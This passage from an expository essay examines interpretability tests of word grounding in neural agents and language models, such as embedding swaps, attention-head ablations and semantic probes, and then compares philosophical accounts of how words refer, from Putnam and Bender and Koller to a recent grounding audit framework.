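Swapping the embeddings of "red" and "blue" should send an agent to the blue box when the instruction asks for the red one. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because in most networks words enter only through their embeddings, so swapping two embeddings has the same effect as exchanging the two words in the instruction. An agent that had memorised "red box" and "blue box" as whole phrases would also go to the blue box.

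The swap does expose an agent that ignores the word, like some of the robot models in section 1. Swapping only part of each vector can expose an agent that uses the word but not what the table measures. The table depends only on the part that lies in the span of the attribute embeddings, which has at most nine of the grid-world agent's 32 dimensions. If the agent still goes to the blue box when only that part is swapped, its behaviour depends on what the table measures. If it still goes to the red box, it must recognise the words by something else.

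The formula determines the results of the edit and the swap for the grid-world goal finder, except for how the planner would respond to the altered scores. In a network with more layers, someone would have to run both tests to learn the results.

Even a successful edit may not single out one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to check every candidate part, and many different parts reproduced its behaviour perfectly. They also changed values inside the network and compared the effects with the predictions of two incompatible algorithms. Both sets of predictions matched perfectly. Edits are therefore most useful when rival readings predict different errors.

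### Scene words and spoken words

Wu and colleagues combined a behavioural test with interventions inside language models. They trained the models on text from CHILDES, which contains transcripts of conversations with children and notes on what people were doing. The notes and the speech use separate tokens, as described in section 1.

In one test, a child "asked for a new book" in the scene note, and the child's remark begins "I love this". The researchers measured the surprisal of the spoken word "book" as the next token, then replaced the book in the scene with each of the other 99 nouns in turn. They did this for all 100 nouns, using ten templates per noun that were not in the training text. They trained each model design five times from different random starts.

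Their measure, *grounding information gain*, is the average amount by which the matching scene reduces surprisal. For a word *v* it is

G(v) = (1/N) Σₙ (1/M) Σ_u [ s(v | cₙ(u)) − s(v | cₙ(v)) ]

where *u* runs over the other nouns, s is the surprisal of the spoken word, and cₙ(u) is template *n* with *u* in the scene. N is 10 and M is 99.

To take a made-up case with one template and three other nouns, suppose that the model gives the spoken word "book" these probabilities:

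| Noun in the scene | Probability of "book" | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| book | 0.020 | 3.91 |
| toy | 0.005 | 5.30 |
| box | 0.004 | 5.52 |
| horse | 0.001 | 6.91 |

The average surprisal for the three mismatched scenes is 5.91, so the gain is 5.91 − 3.91 = 2.00. Since e² is about 7.4, the matching scene makes the word about 7.4 times as likely as a typical mismatched one. A gain of zero would mean that the choice of noun in the scene made no difference.

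In the transformers, surprisal kept falling during training when the scene matched but soon levelled off at a high value when it did not, so the gain kept growing.

### Is it only co-occurrence?

The models might have learned only which scene tokens and spoken tokens tend to appear together. To check, Wu and colleagues counted the stretches of 512 training tokens that contained both tokens for a word, and measured how well the logarithm of this count predicted the word's gain. The share of variance explained rose early in training and then fell, while the gain kept increasing.

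This is weaker evidence than it might seem. Even if a model learned all the pairs from co-occurrence, differences in their frequency may not matter once it has seen each pair often enough to learn it.

Ma (2025), one of the project's lead researchers, describes a more direct test in the blog post *Test-Time Training Done Better*. The researchers removed all the stretches of training data that contained both tokens for the same word, about a third of the total, and trained the model again. The difference between matching and mismatched scenes shrank but was still noticeable. The model may have learned the link indirectly. For example, scene notes about books could occur alongside talk of reading, and talk of reading elsewhere could contain the spoken word "book". That would still be learning from co-occurrence, though not from seeing the two tokens together.

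### The heads that carry the link

Wu and colleagues then looked for the link inside a 12-layer transformer. They estimated how much each attention connection contributed to the prediction, and found that the connections from the scene word to the position just before the spoken word contributed most in layers 7 to 9. They also trained a small converter for each layer to predict the next word from that layer's activations. Predictions of the spoken word from the early layers were poor even late in training, and they improved markedly starting at layer 7.

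They called an attention head an *aggregate head* if at least 30% of its estimated contribution came from the connection between the scene word and the position where the model predicts the spoken word. They set the outputs of these heads to zero and compared the result with doing the same to an equal number of random heads in each layer.

| Training steps | Average number of aggregate heads | Surprisal, no heads off | Random heads off | Aggregate heads off |
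|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.07 | 9.34 | 9.34 | 9.34 |
| 5,000 | 2.28 | 6.38 | 6.39 | 6.51 |
| 10,000 | 5.09 | 5.30 | 5.29 | 5.86 |
| 20,000 | 6.71 | 4.77 | 4.76 | 5.62 |

At 20,000 steps, switching off about seven aggregate heads reduced the typical probability of the right word from 0.85% to 0.36%, while switching off random heads had almost no effect. Switching off *gather heads*, which collect information at the scene word from earlier tokens, did no harm. Ma's explanation is that the model can get the information it uses directly from the scene word in one step.

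These results are good evidence that the model uses the scene word, but random heads are a weak control. Wu and colleagues selected the aggregate heads because they seemed to contribute to the prediction, so we would expect removing them to hurt it more than removing random heads. A stricter control would remove heads that contribute as much but draw on other words. The table also gives surprisal rather than the gain, which would not change if removing the heads raised surprisal equally for mismatched scenes.

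The pattern also appeared when photographs replaced the scene notes, though the gain was smaller. A vision network that had never been trained on text processed the images, and for mismatched scenes an image generator painted over the object. After 300,000 steps, switching off about 34 aggregate heads raised surprisal from 7.69 to 8.96, while switching off random heads raised it to 8.11. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, a full-sized model that accepts images, the researchers found many heads of this type but did not test the effect of switching them off.

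### Where the link fails, and where a table would miss it

LSTMs are an older type of network that processes text one token at a time and keeps a running summary of fixed size. They did not learn to use the scene, and their surprisal was nearly the same for matching and mismatched scenes. The small gain from matching scenes followed the co-occurrence counts more and more closely during training, which suggests the LSTMs had learned these statistics but could not use them well for prediction.

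Wu and colleagues attribute the LSTM's failure to learn the link to its inability to look up an earlier token by its content. Mamba-2, a newer design, also keeps a fixed-size summary but did learn the link, so the summary can't be the whole explanation. Ma acknowledges that the newer designs may simply have more capacity.

The transformer makes the link in context, when a head in the middle layers carries information from a particular scene word to the position where the model uses it. The association itself must be stored in the weights, since the two tokens for "book" have nothing else in common, but it can be spread over the embeddings, the heads' matrices and the layers before them. The two embeddings of "book" need not be similar, so a table of their cosines could look random even if the model uses the link reliably. As with the tiny transformer in section 6, a researcher would have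 to include the matrices along the path in the comparison, and here the path also depends on the text.

*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes another link that exists only in context. In a small model trained on patterns, three first-layer heads labelled each token by its relation to the others. For example, they labelled a token with the symbol B if it repeated the token before it. The same token could have a different label in the next example, so no fixed entry in a table could record its label.

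The scene notes are themselves text, so the experiment leaves open whether the scene tokens are grounded, a question for section 8.

### Changing what the instructions mean

Researchers looking for meaning in activations often train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts some property from the activations. As with the fitted maps in section 6, the probe itself may compute part of that property. Jin and Rinard (2023) devised a test for this in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*.

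They trained a transformer with 350 million parameters on 500,000 short programs that steer a robot around an 8-by-8 grid. The programs use five instructions: move, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. Before each program, the text gives five examples showing the grid at the start and end, but never the steps in between. By the end of training, 92.4% of the programs the model wrote for new examples were correct.

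Jin and Rinard then trained probes on the model's activations partway through a program to predict the robot's position, direction and whether it faced an obstacle. The probes often succeeded. But the activations might contain only the starting grid and a list of the instructions so far, and the probe could have learned to work out the robot's state from these.

To separate these possibilities, they changed the meanings of the instructions without changing the model. In the "flip" version, left and right are swapped. In the "adversarial" version, all five instructions have new meanings. For instance, "turn right" moves the robot forward. They recalculated the robot's state at each step of the same programs and trained new probes on the same activations. If the activations held only a list of instructions, a probe should learn the new meanings as easily as the old ones.

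| Probe | Original meanings | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One-layer network | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two-layer network | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Every probe did worse with the new meanings, so the activations fit the original ones better. The drops were larger in the adversarial version, perhaps partly because four of its five instructions turn the robot, compared with two originally, which could make the robot's direction harder to track. The flip version is a fairer comparison because it mostly mirrors the robot's path. Its drops were small, at 1.7 to 5.9 percentage points, but they generally grew as the model got better at writing programs, which would be hard to explain if the probes were computing the robot's movements on their own.

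The size of a drop in the probe's accuracy doesn't measure how much the model represents, because a powerful probe can sometimes calculate the new state from a representation of the old one, which would make the drop smaller. The choice of new meanings matters for the same reason. If someone tested a linear map from word vectors to colours by rotating all the hues, the map could include the rotation and fit just as well, whatever the model had learned.

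Jin and Rinard tested what the model represents, but in MIT News' *LLMs develop their own understanding of reality as their language abilities improve*, Rinard calls it an open question whether the model reasons with its internal picture of the grid when it solves a problem. Researchers could test this by altering the activations to represent the robot in a different position, then checking whether the model's next instruction suits that position. Jin and Rinard cite an earlier experiment of this kind on a transformer trained on transcripts of the board game Othello. When the researchers edited the model's internal record of the board, its subsequent moves fitted the edited board.

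## What the weights leave open about reference

Edits and swaps can establish that an agent's behaviour depends on a pairing between words and codes, but not what the words are about, because two agents with identical weights could use "red" for different colours.

### Two worlds with the same codes

Someone could build Spilsbury and Ilin's grid world out of real painted balls, boxes and keys, with a sensor that reads each object's colour and sends the agent an integer. In World A, the sensor sends 0 for red and 2 for blue. World B swaps these two codes and also swaps the colours of the red and blue objects, but its rooms are otherwise the same.

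The agent therefore receives the same integers and the same instruction text in both worlds. The program that supplies the demonstrations reads codes, not colours, so it makes the same moves. If both training runs also start from the same random numbers, they proceed identically and produce agents with identical weights. But given the instruction "go to the red box", the agent in World A goes to a red box and the agent in World B goes to a blue one.

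If "red" is about red things in World A and blue things in World B, something other than the weights must make the difference. The weights still don't establish the reference claim if one denies this difference and holds that "red" refers to the code 0 in both worlds, or to nothing in either. On either view, the word isn't about red things even in World A.

This case is stronger than the one in section 1, where the programmers changed only the documentation. Here a different paint causes the code 0 in each world, and a theory of reference could use that physical fact.

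The correspondence claim holds in both worlds if the attributes are codes, since all nine words match the right code. If the attributes are colours of paint, a researcher also needs to know what "red" is supposed to mean in World B. There are two possible histories:

- *Dialect*: people in World B have always called blue things "red" and red things "blue". The agent has all nine words right.
- *Crossed wires*: people in World B speak ordinary English, but a technician connected the sensor wrongly. The agent has seven words right and two wrong.

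The weights are the same in either case, so something other than the weights must determine the truth table. This does not affect the use claim. Overwriting an entry of the cosine table would produce the same errors in both worlds, and both agents would do equally well on held-out combinations of codes.

### Putnam's two arguments

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1975 that what a word refers to can depend on things outside the speaker's head. Mandelkern and Linzen retell his best-known example in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023). Twin Earth looks just like Earth, but the liquid in its rivers has the chemical composition XYZ instead of H₂O. Before anyone knows chemistry, speakers on both planets have the same beliefs about "water", but the word refers to H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth because those are the liquids that people there have been calling "water". Similarly,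 the two grid-world agents have the same weights, but their words refer to different things.

Putnam's second argument, in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), is that structure alone fits many interpretations. Suppose a room has a red ball on the left and a blue box on the right, and we reinterpret the language so that "red" and "ball" apply to the box, and "blue" and "box" apply to the ball. "The ball is red" is still true, because both words now apply to the box. "The ball is left of the box" also stays true if we reinterpret "left of" to mean "right of". If we reinterpret the other words to match the swap, every sentence keeps its truth value.

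Putnam proved that all the words of a language can be reinterpreted to refer to different things without changing which sentences are true, either in the actual world or in any other possible situation. The relations among sentences, and which sentences are true, therefore can't fix what the words refer to.

A perfect grid-world table is especially easy to reinterpret. Each colour word has a cosine of 1 with one code and 0 with the rest, so nothing in the pattern distinguishes one colour from another. There are 4,320 ways to assign the six colours and three types to the codes without changing any relation in the table, and World B is one of them.

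One can reasonably reject most of Putnam's reinterpretations as absurd because they make words refer to things that did not cause people to use them. People say "red" when they see red things, not because of whatever object a philosopher has substituted. But this objection relies on facts about causes, which are not in the weights.

### The case against meaning from text alone

Unlike the grid-world agent, which has a sensor, a text-only model has only words. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that such a model can't learn meaning. As *Understanding Natural Language Understanding Systems* (2023) summarises the argument, meaning is a relation between a linguistic form and a communicative intent about something outside language. A system that receives only the forms has only one side of that relation.

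In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two people on separate islands talk over an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns of the signals well enough to impersonate one of the islanders. According to *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023), the octopus is supposed to fail when an islander asks how to build a coconut catapult or what to do about a bear. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, takes the argument to be that harder questions would necessarily expose the octopus's shallow understanding.

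That prediction now looks wrong, since language models give sensible answers to such questions. But the claim about meaning doesn't depend on the prediction. The agent in World B does exactly as well with the codes as the agent in World A, yet one can still ask which colour its "red" refers to.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, give a version of the swap for language models. They imagine a community that speaks English\*, which has the same syntax as English but very different meanings. A model trained on the community's texts would plausibly learn "exactly the same weights" as a model trained on English and produce the same outputs.

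The swap is harder to arrange in text than in the grid world. If people exchanged only the meanings of "red" and "blue", their books would say that ripe tomatoes are blue, so the training data and the weights would differ from ours. For the text to stay the same, the meanings of "tomato", "ripe" and nearly every other word must also change in English\*, as in Putnam's proof. The weights of a language model therefore exclude many small reinterpretations, as long as some other words keep their meanings.

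Hattiangadi and Schoubye mainly argue that a speaker's intentions determine what a word means on a particular occasion. If someone says that a bat is stuck in the window, "bat" means the animal or the sports equipment, depending on which one the speaker had in mind. They argue that a language model has no such intention, partly because it encodes "bat" as the same vector in either case.

This last point is true only of the input embedding, since the activations for "bat" in later layers can differ between a sentence about caves and one about cricket. A more serious difficulty is that the theory explains what a speaker's word means by the concept that led to it, which leaves open what makes that concept about flying mammals. Hattiangadi and Schoubye don't aim to answer this, and the same question arises for the grid-world agent.

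### Reference inherited from a community

Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the inputs to a language model are words with a history of use, not just bare forms, and that this history may be enough for the model's words to refer.

In their example, ants in the sand happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The pattern isn't about anyone. But suppose that Luke, who has never heard of Peano, reads the same sentence in a short article and texts it to a friend. Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved incompleteness. Luke's only substantial belief about Peano fits Gödel better, but the name still refers to Peano because Luke got it from people whose use of it goes back to Peano.

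Reference can also depend on experts. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but their word "elm" still refers to elms. Speakers apparently don't need sensory experience of the trees, so lacking it doesn't by itself prevent a language model's words from referring.

Under this account, "red" refers to blue things in the dialect version of World B and to red things in the crossed-wires version. With crossed wires, the agent's word would refer to red things even though the agent has never gone to a red box when asked for one. That sounds odd, but Luke likewise refers to Peano despite never having had a correct belief about him.

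The account applies only if the agent belongs to the community. Mandelkern and Linzen consider membership the crucial question about language models and leave it open, though they think a chatbot's ordinary conversation counts in its favour. The grid-world agent is a much weaker candidate because it can receive only 36 different sentences and never says anything.

Membership may also require an intention to use words as others do. Hattiangadi and Schoubye cite the philosopher Saul Kripke's example of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark, and so no longer uses it to refer to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen allow that such an intention may be necessary, but only one undemanding enough for a young child to have.

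The weights do not contain a word's history. If membership in a language community requires an implicit representation of oneself as one speaker among others, researchers could look for that representation inside the model. They would still need to know which community's texts the model had learned from.

### Reference from selection in training

Coelho Mollo and Millière require two things for referential grounding. An internal state must carry information about something in the world, even if the causal chain is long. Evolution, learning or training must also have selected that state because carrying that information helped the system succeed.

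"The Vector Grounding Problem" argues that text-only models can meet the first condition for reference, a causal connection to the world, because people who live in the world write the text. Humans rely on similarly indirect chains to learn about quarks and ancient cities. The second condition is that a model's internal states were selected because they carry information about the world. The paper's main example is fine-tuning for factual accuracy, which preserves such states because whether an answer is accurate depends on how the world is. The paper suggests more tentatively that prediction alone may be enough in tightly constrained domains, such as board games, where keeping track of the board helps a model predict the next move.

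In this account, a camera or a robot body doesn't guarantee grounding, since a model that receives images may have learned only about patterns of pixels. But Coelho Mollo and Millière find recent robot models more interesting, because their training connects perception and action with success in the world.

In World A, training strengthened the link between "red" and a code that red paint caused. In World B, it strengthened the same link, but blue paint caused the code. The account therefore suggests that "red" is about blue things in World B, even with crossed wires. If the word instead inherits its reference from a community, it refers to red things in that case.

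But selection may not favour the paint over the code. Throughout training in World A, the code 0 and red paint always occurred together, and the training loss depended only on the codes. One could equally say that training selected the agent's state for carrying information about the code, which is just a number from the sensor. Fine-tuning raises a similar problem. Human raters reward the answers they believe, so a model's states could have survived because they carry information about raters' opinions. The theory needs a rule for which link in the causal chain a state refers to.

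A reader of Coelho Mollo and Millière's post objected that engineers also tune simple industrial controllers until their internal states guide successful behaviour. The comparison is fair, but it weakens the post's argument less than it seems to, because Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that some internal states have content. They explicitly deny that this implies a mind or an understanding of language, and they think the content of a model's states may not match any human concept.

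Inspecting the weights can show that a state exists and affects the output, but not what caused the inputs during training or which successes led training to keep the state. Those facts have to come from records of the data, the sensor and the training objective.

### Reference from shared structure

In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, Ramidi and Scharp (2026) propose that a structure found in many kinds of data grounds words. They review evidence that networks trained separately on text, images, sound or brain recordings arrange their vectors in similar ways. In one experiment they cite, researchers matched images to words without paired examples and got 51.1% right on a ten-class benchmark, where guessing would get 10%.

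Their explanation is that things that occur together in people's experience lead people to write the corresponding words together. The same experience shapes photographs and recordings. They suggest that the outputs of language models have meaning if the words have the right patterns of co-occurrence and these patterns were "caused in the right way".

They use this to answer the octopus argument. Suppose the octopus has a camera and learns an embedding of its pictures. It could then search for a transformation that lines up this embedding with the one it learned from the cable. With that transformation, it could produce a picture of a coconut without ever having seen one.

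This would be an impressive way to learn what the words stand for, with surprisingly little outside help. But the camera supplies a connection to the world that Bender and Koller's octopus did not have, so the reply doesn't refute the claim that form alone isn't enough to learn meaning.

Matching by structure also works only if some items are more alike than others, as orange is more like red than like blue. In the perfect grid-world table, every colour is equally unlike every other, so all 720 ways of matching the six colour words with real colours would score the same. The method would have no basis for choosing World A over World B.

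Ramidi and Scharp give a reason not to treat shared structure as sufficient for reference. The word "dragon" has nearly the same neighbours in English and Portuguese, and pictures of dragons resemble pictures of serpents and monsters, even though dragons do not exist. This is one of their objections to the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which they interpret as the claim that the shared structure represents the fundamental level of reality. They also acknowledge that some of the similarity between embeddings may come from similar training methods, or from humans having produced all the data.

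Ramidi and Scharp's account therefore depends heavily on the words "caused in the right way", and they only sketch what the right way is. Researchers can find the structure in the weights but not what caused it.

### Grounding as correlation

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has defined symbol grounding as a correlation between symbols in an agent's mind and features of the world. This correlation should hold across a large set of environments. His definition makes grounding measurable.

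Let the symbol be the colour part of a cell's score when the instruction contains "red". With perfect embeddings, it is high for the code 0 and low for every other code. If the six colours are equally common, its correlations are as follows:

| Environments | With red paint | With blue paint | With the code 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World A only | 1 | −0.2 | 1 |
| World B only | −0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Half from each world | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |

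Anyone with the weights, a description of the sensor and a sample of rooms could calculate these numbers without knowing how the agent was trained, so weights plus data about the world would be enough. But the answer depends on which environments the researcher includes, and in the mixed set the best grounding for the symbol is the code.

Stuart Armstrong (2020), in *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified*, accepts this sort of dependence. He suggests asking what an agent's symbols are grounded as, and in which contexts, instead of whether they are well grounded.

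He also illustrates how much the weights leave out with an encyclopaedia written in Linear A, an ancient script that no one can read. The encyclopaedia would be almost useless alone, but a short text in both Linear A and English could serve as a key to all of it. If the encyclopaedia were random symbols, any key that turned it into facts about the world would have to contain those facts itself. The short key works because the encyclopaedia's writer already knew about the world.

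The weights of the grid-world agent are like the encyclopaedia, and a description of the sensor is like the key. Choosing among the 4,320 assignments of colours and types to codes takes only about 12 bits of information, and choosing between World A and World B takes one, but no analysis of the weights can recover those bits.

In his original problem, Harnad asked for meaning that doesn't depend on an outside interpreter, and Armstrong's approach gives up part of that. In one of Armstrong's examples, an agent feels fear and disgust together only when it is cold. An observer can treat the combination as a symbol for "cold" and use it to predict the temperature, even if the agent has no such symbol. The correlation is real, but describing it as a symbol is the observer's choice.

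Correlation also has trouble with mistakes. Suppose someone moves World A's agent to the dialect version of World B and tells it to go to the red box. It goes to a blue one, as the agent trained there does. Theories based on history can say that the moved agent has made a mistake and the one trained in World B hasn't, although their weights and movements are identical. The correlation measured in World B alone is the same for both.

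The table compares what "red" would refer to under each account, assuming that the agent counts as a member of the language community and that selection favours the paint over the code.

| Account | World B, dialect | World B, crossed wires | World A's agent, moved to World B | Facts needed besides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandelkern and Linzen | Blue things | Red things | Red things | The word's history and the agent's membership of a community |
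| Coelho Mollo and Millière | Blue things | Blue things | Red things | What caused the inputs, and what training selected for |
| Ramidi and Scharp | Blue things | Unclear | Red things | What caused the patterns in the data |
| Armstrong | Blue things | Blue things | Blue things, if measured in World B | The sensor and a choice of environments |
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Intentions, which they argue language models lack |

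### An audit instead of a verdict

Philosophers are unlikely to settle soon on one of these accounts. *On Measuring Grounding and Generalizing Grounding Problems* (Quigley and Maynard, 2025) proposes a framework that researchers can use in the meantime. It replaces the question of whether a system is grounded with an audit against several criteria. Before starting, the auditor specifies the context, the type of meaning, the disturbances the system should withstand, the population of cases and what each word is supposed to mean.

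Quigley and Maynard tested the audit on a small navigator that they trained on six of eight possible commands. Each command combines a colour, which names a landmark, with a direction, which names a step away from it. The navigator's interpretation of each word was accurate, and it succeeded on one of the two new commands. On the other, "red west", it stopped 0.58 units from the target, beyond the limit of 0.5. Adding its interpretations of "red" and "west" would have brought it within the limit. The audit located the fault in how the navigator combined the words, which a success rate of seven out of eight would not reveal.

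They did not audit Spilsbury and Ilin's agent, but one can apply their criteria to the published results:

| Criterion | What it asks | Result for the grid-world agent |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | Do the mechanisms belong to the agent, and did it learn them? | It learned the embeddings, α and β. Spilsbury and Ilin designed the separate channels and the multiplication. |
| Preservation | Does each word keep its intended meaning? | Apparently yes for all nine words, but there are no figures for each word. |
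| Faithfulness, correlational | Does the agent interpret whole instructions correctly? | Mostly. The soft F1 score is 0.951, but this is an average and could hide a bad case. |
| Faithfulness, etiological | Does the mechanism contribute to success, and is that why it was kept? | It must contribute, given the design. Its history is unsettled. |
| Robustness | Do small disturbances change the meaning only a little? | Untested. |
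| Compositionality | Does the meaning of the whole follow from the parts, including in new combinations? | Yes. The rule is built in, and the score on held-out combinations is also 0.951. |

The etiological criterion is the hardest to meet. Its first half requires an experiment that disables the mechanism and measures how much success falls. In Quigley and Maynard's navigator, disabling the part that combines the direction with the colour eliminated all seven successes. The design of Spilsbury and Ilin's goal finder leaves little doubt about how such a test would turn out.

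The second half of the criterion concerns history. Spilsbury and Ilin froze the goal finder before they trained the planner, so training never adjusted the goal finder's weights directly for success at reaching objects. But they chose this procedure because joint training had proved unreliable, and Quigley and Maynard count design choices as selection if the designers kept a mechanism because it improved success. An auditor would therefore need records of those choices. Quigley and Maynard mark the historical requirement as "uncertified" even for their own navigator, because they didn't retrain it under different rewards to find out why the mechanism survived.

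A test of robustness needs a carefully chosen disturbance. The colour codes are separate integers, so a code cannot be slightly wrong. Changing 0 to 1 turns a red object into a green one, and the agent should respond differently. A fairer test would add small amounts of noise to the embeddings or reword the agent's instruction, though its vocabulary leaves little room for rewording.

The audit can distinguish World A from World B only through the meanings the auditor declares. If the declared meanings are codes, both agents get the same measurements. If they are English colours, "red" and "blue" fail the preservation test for the agent with crossed wires, which misinterprets 6 of the 18 combinations of colour and type.

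Quigley and Maynard acknowledge that their framework takes the intended meanings as given and is neutral about whether any meaning belongs to the agent itself. Even if an agent satisfied all of its criteria, Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still deny that the agent's words mean anything.
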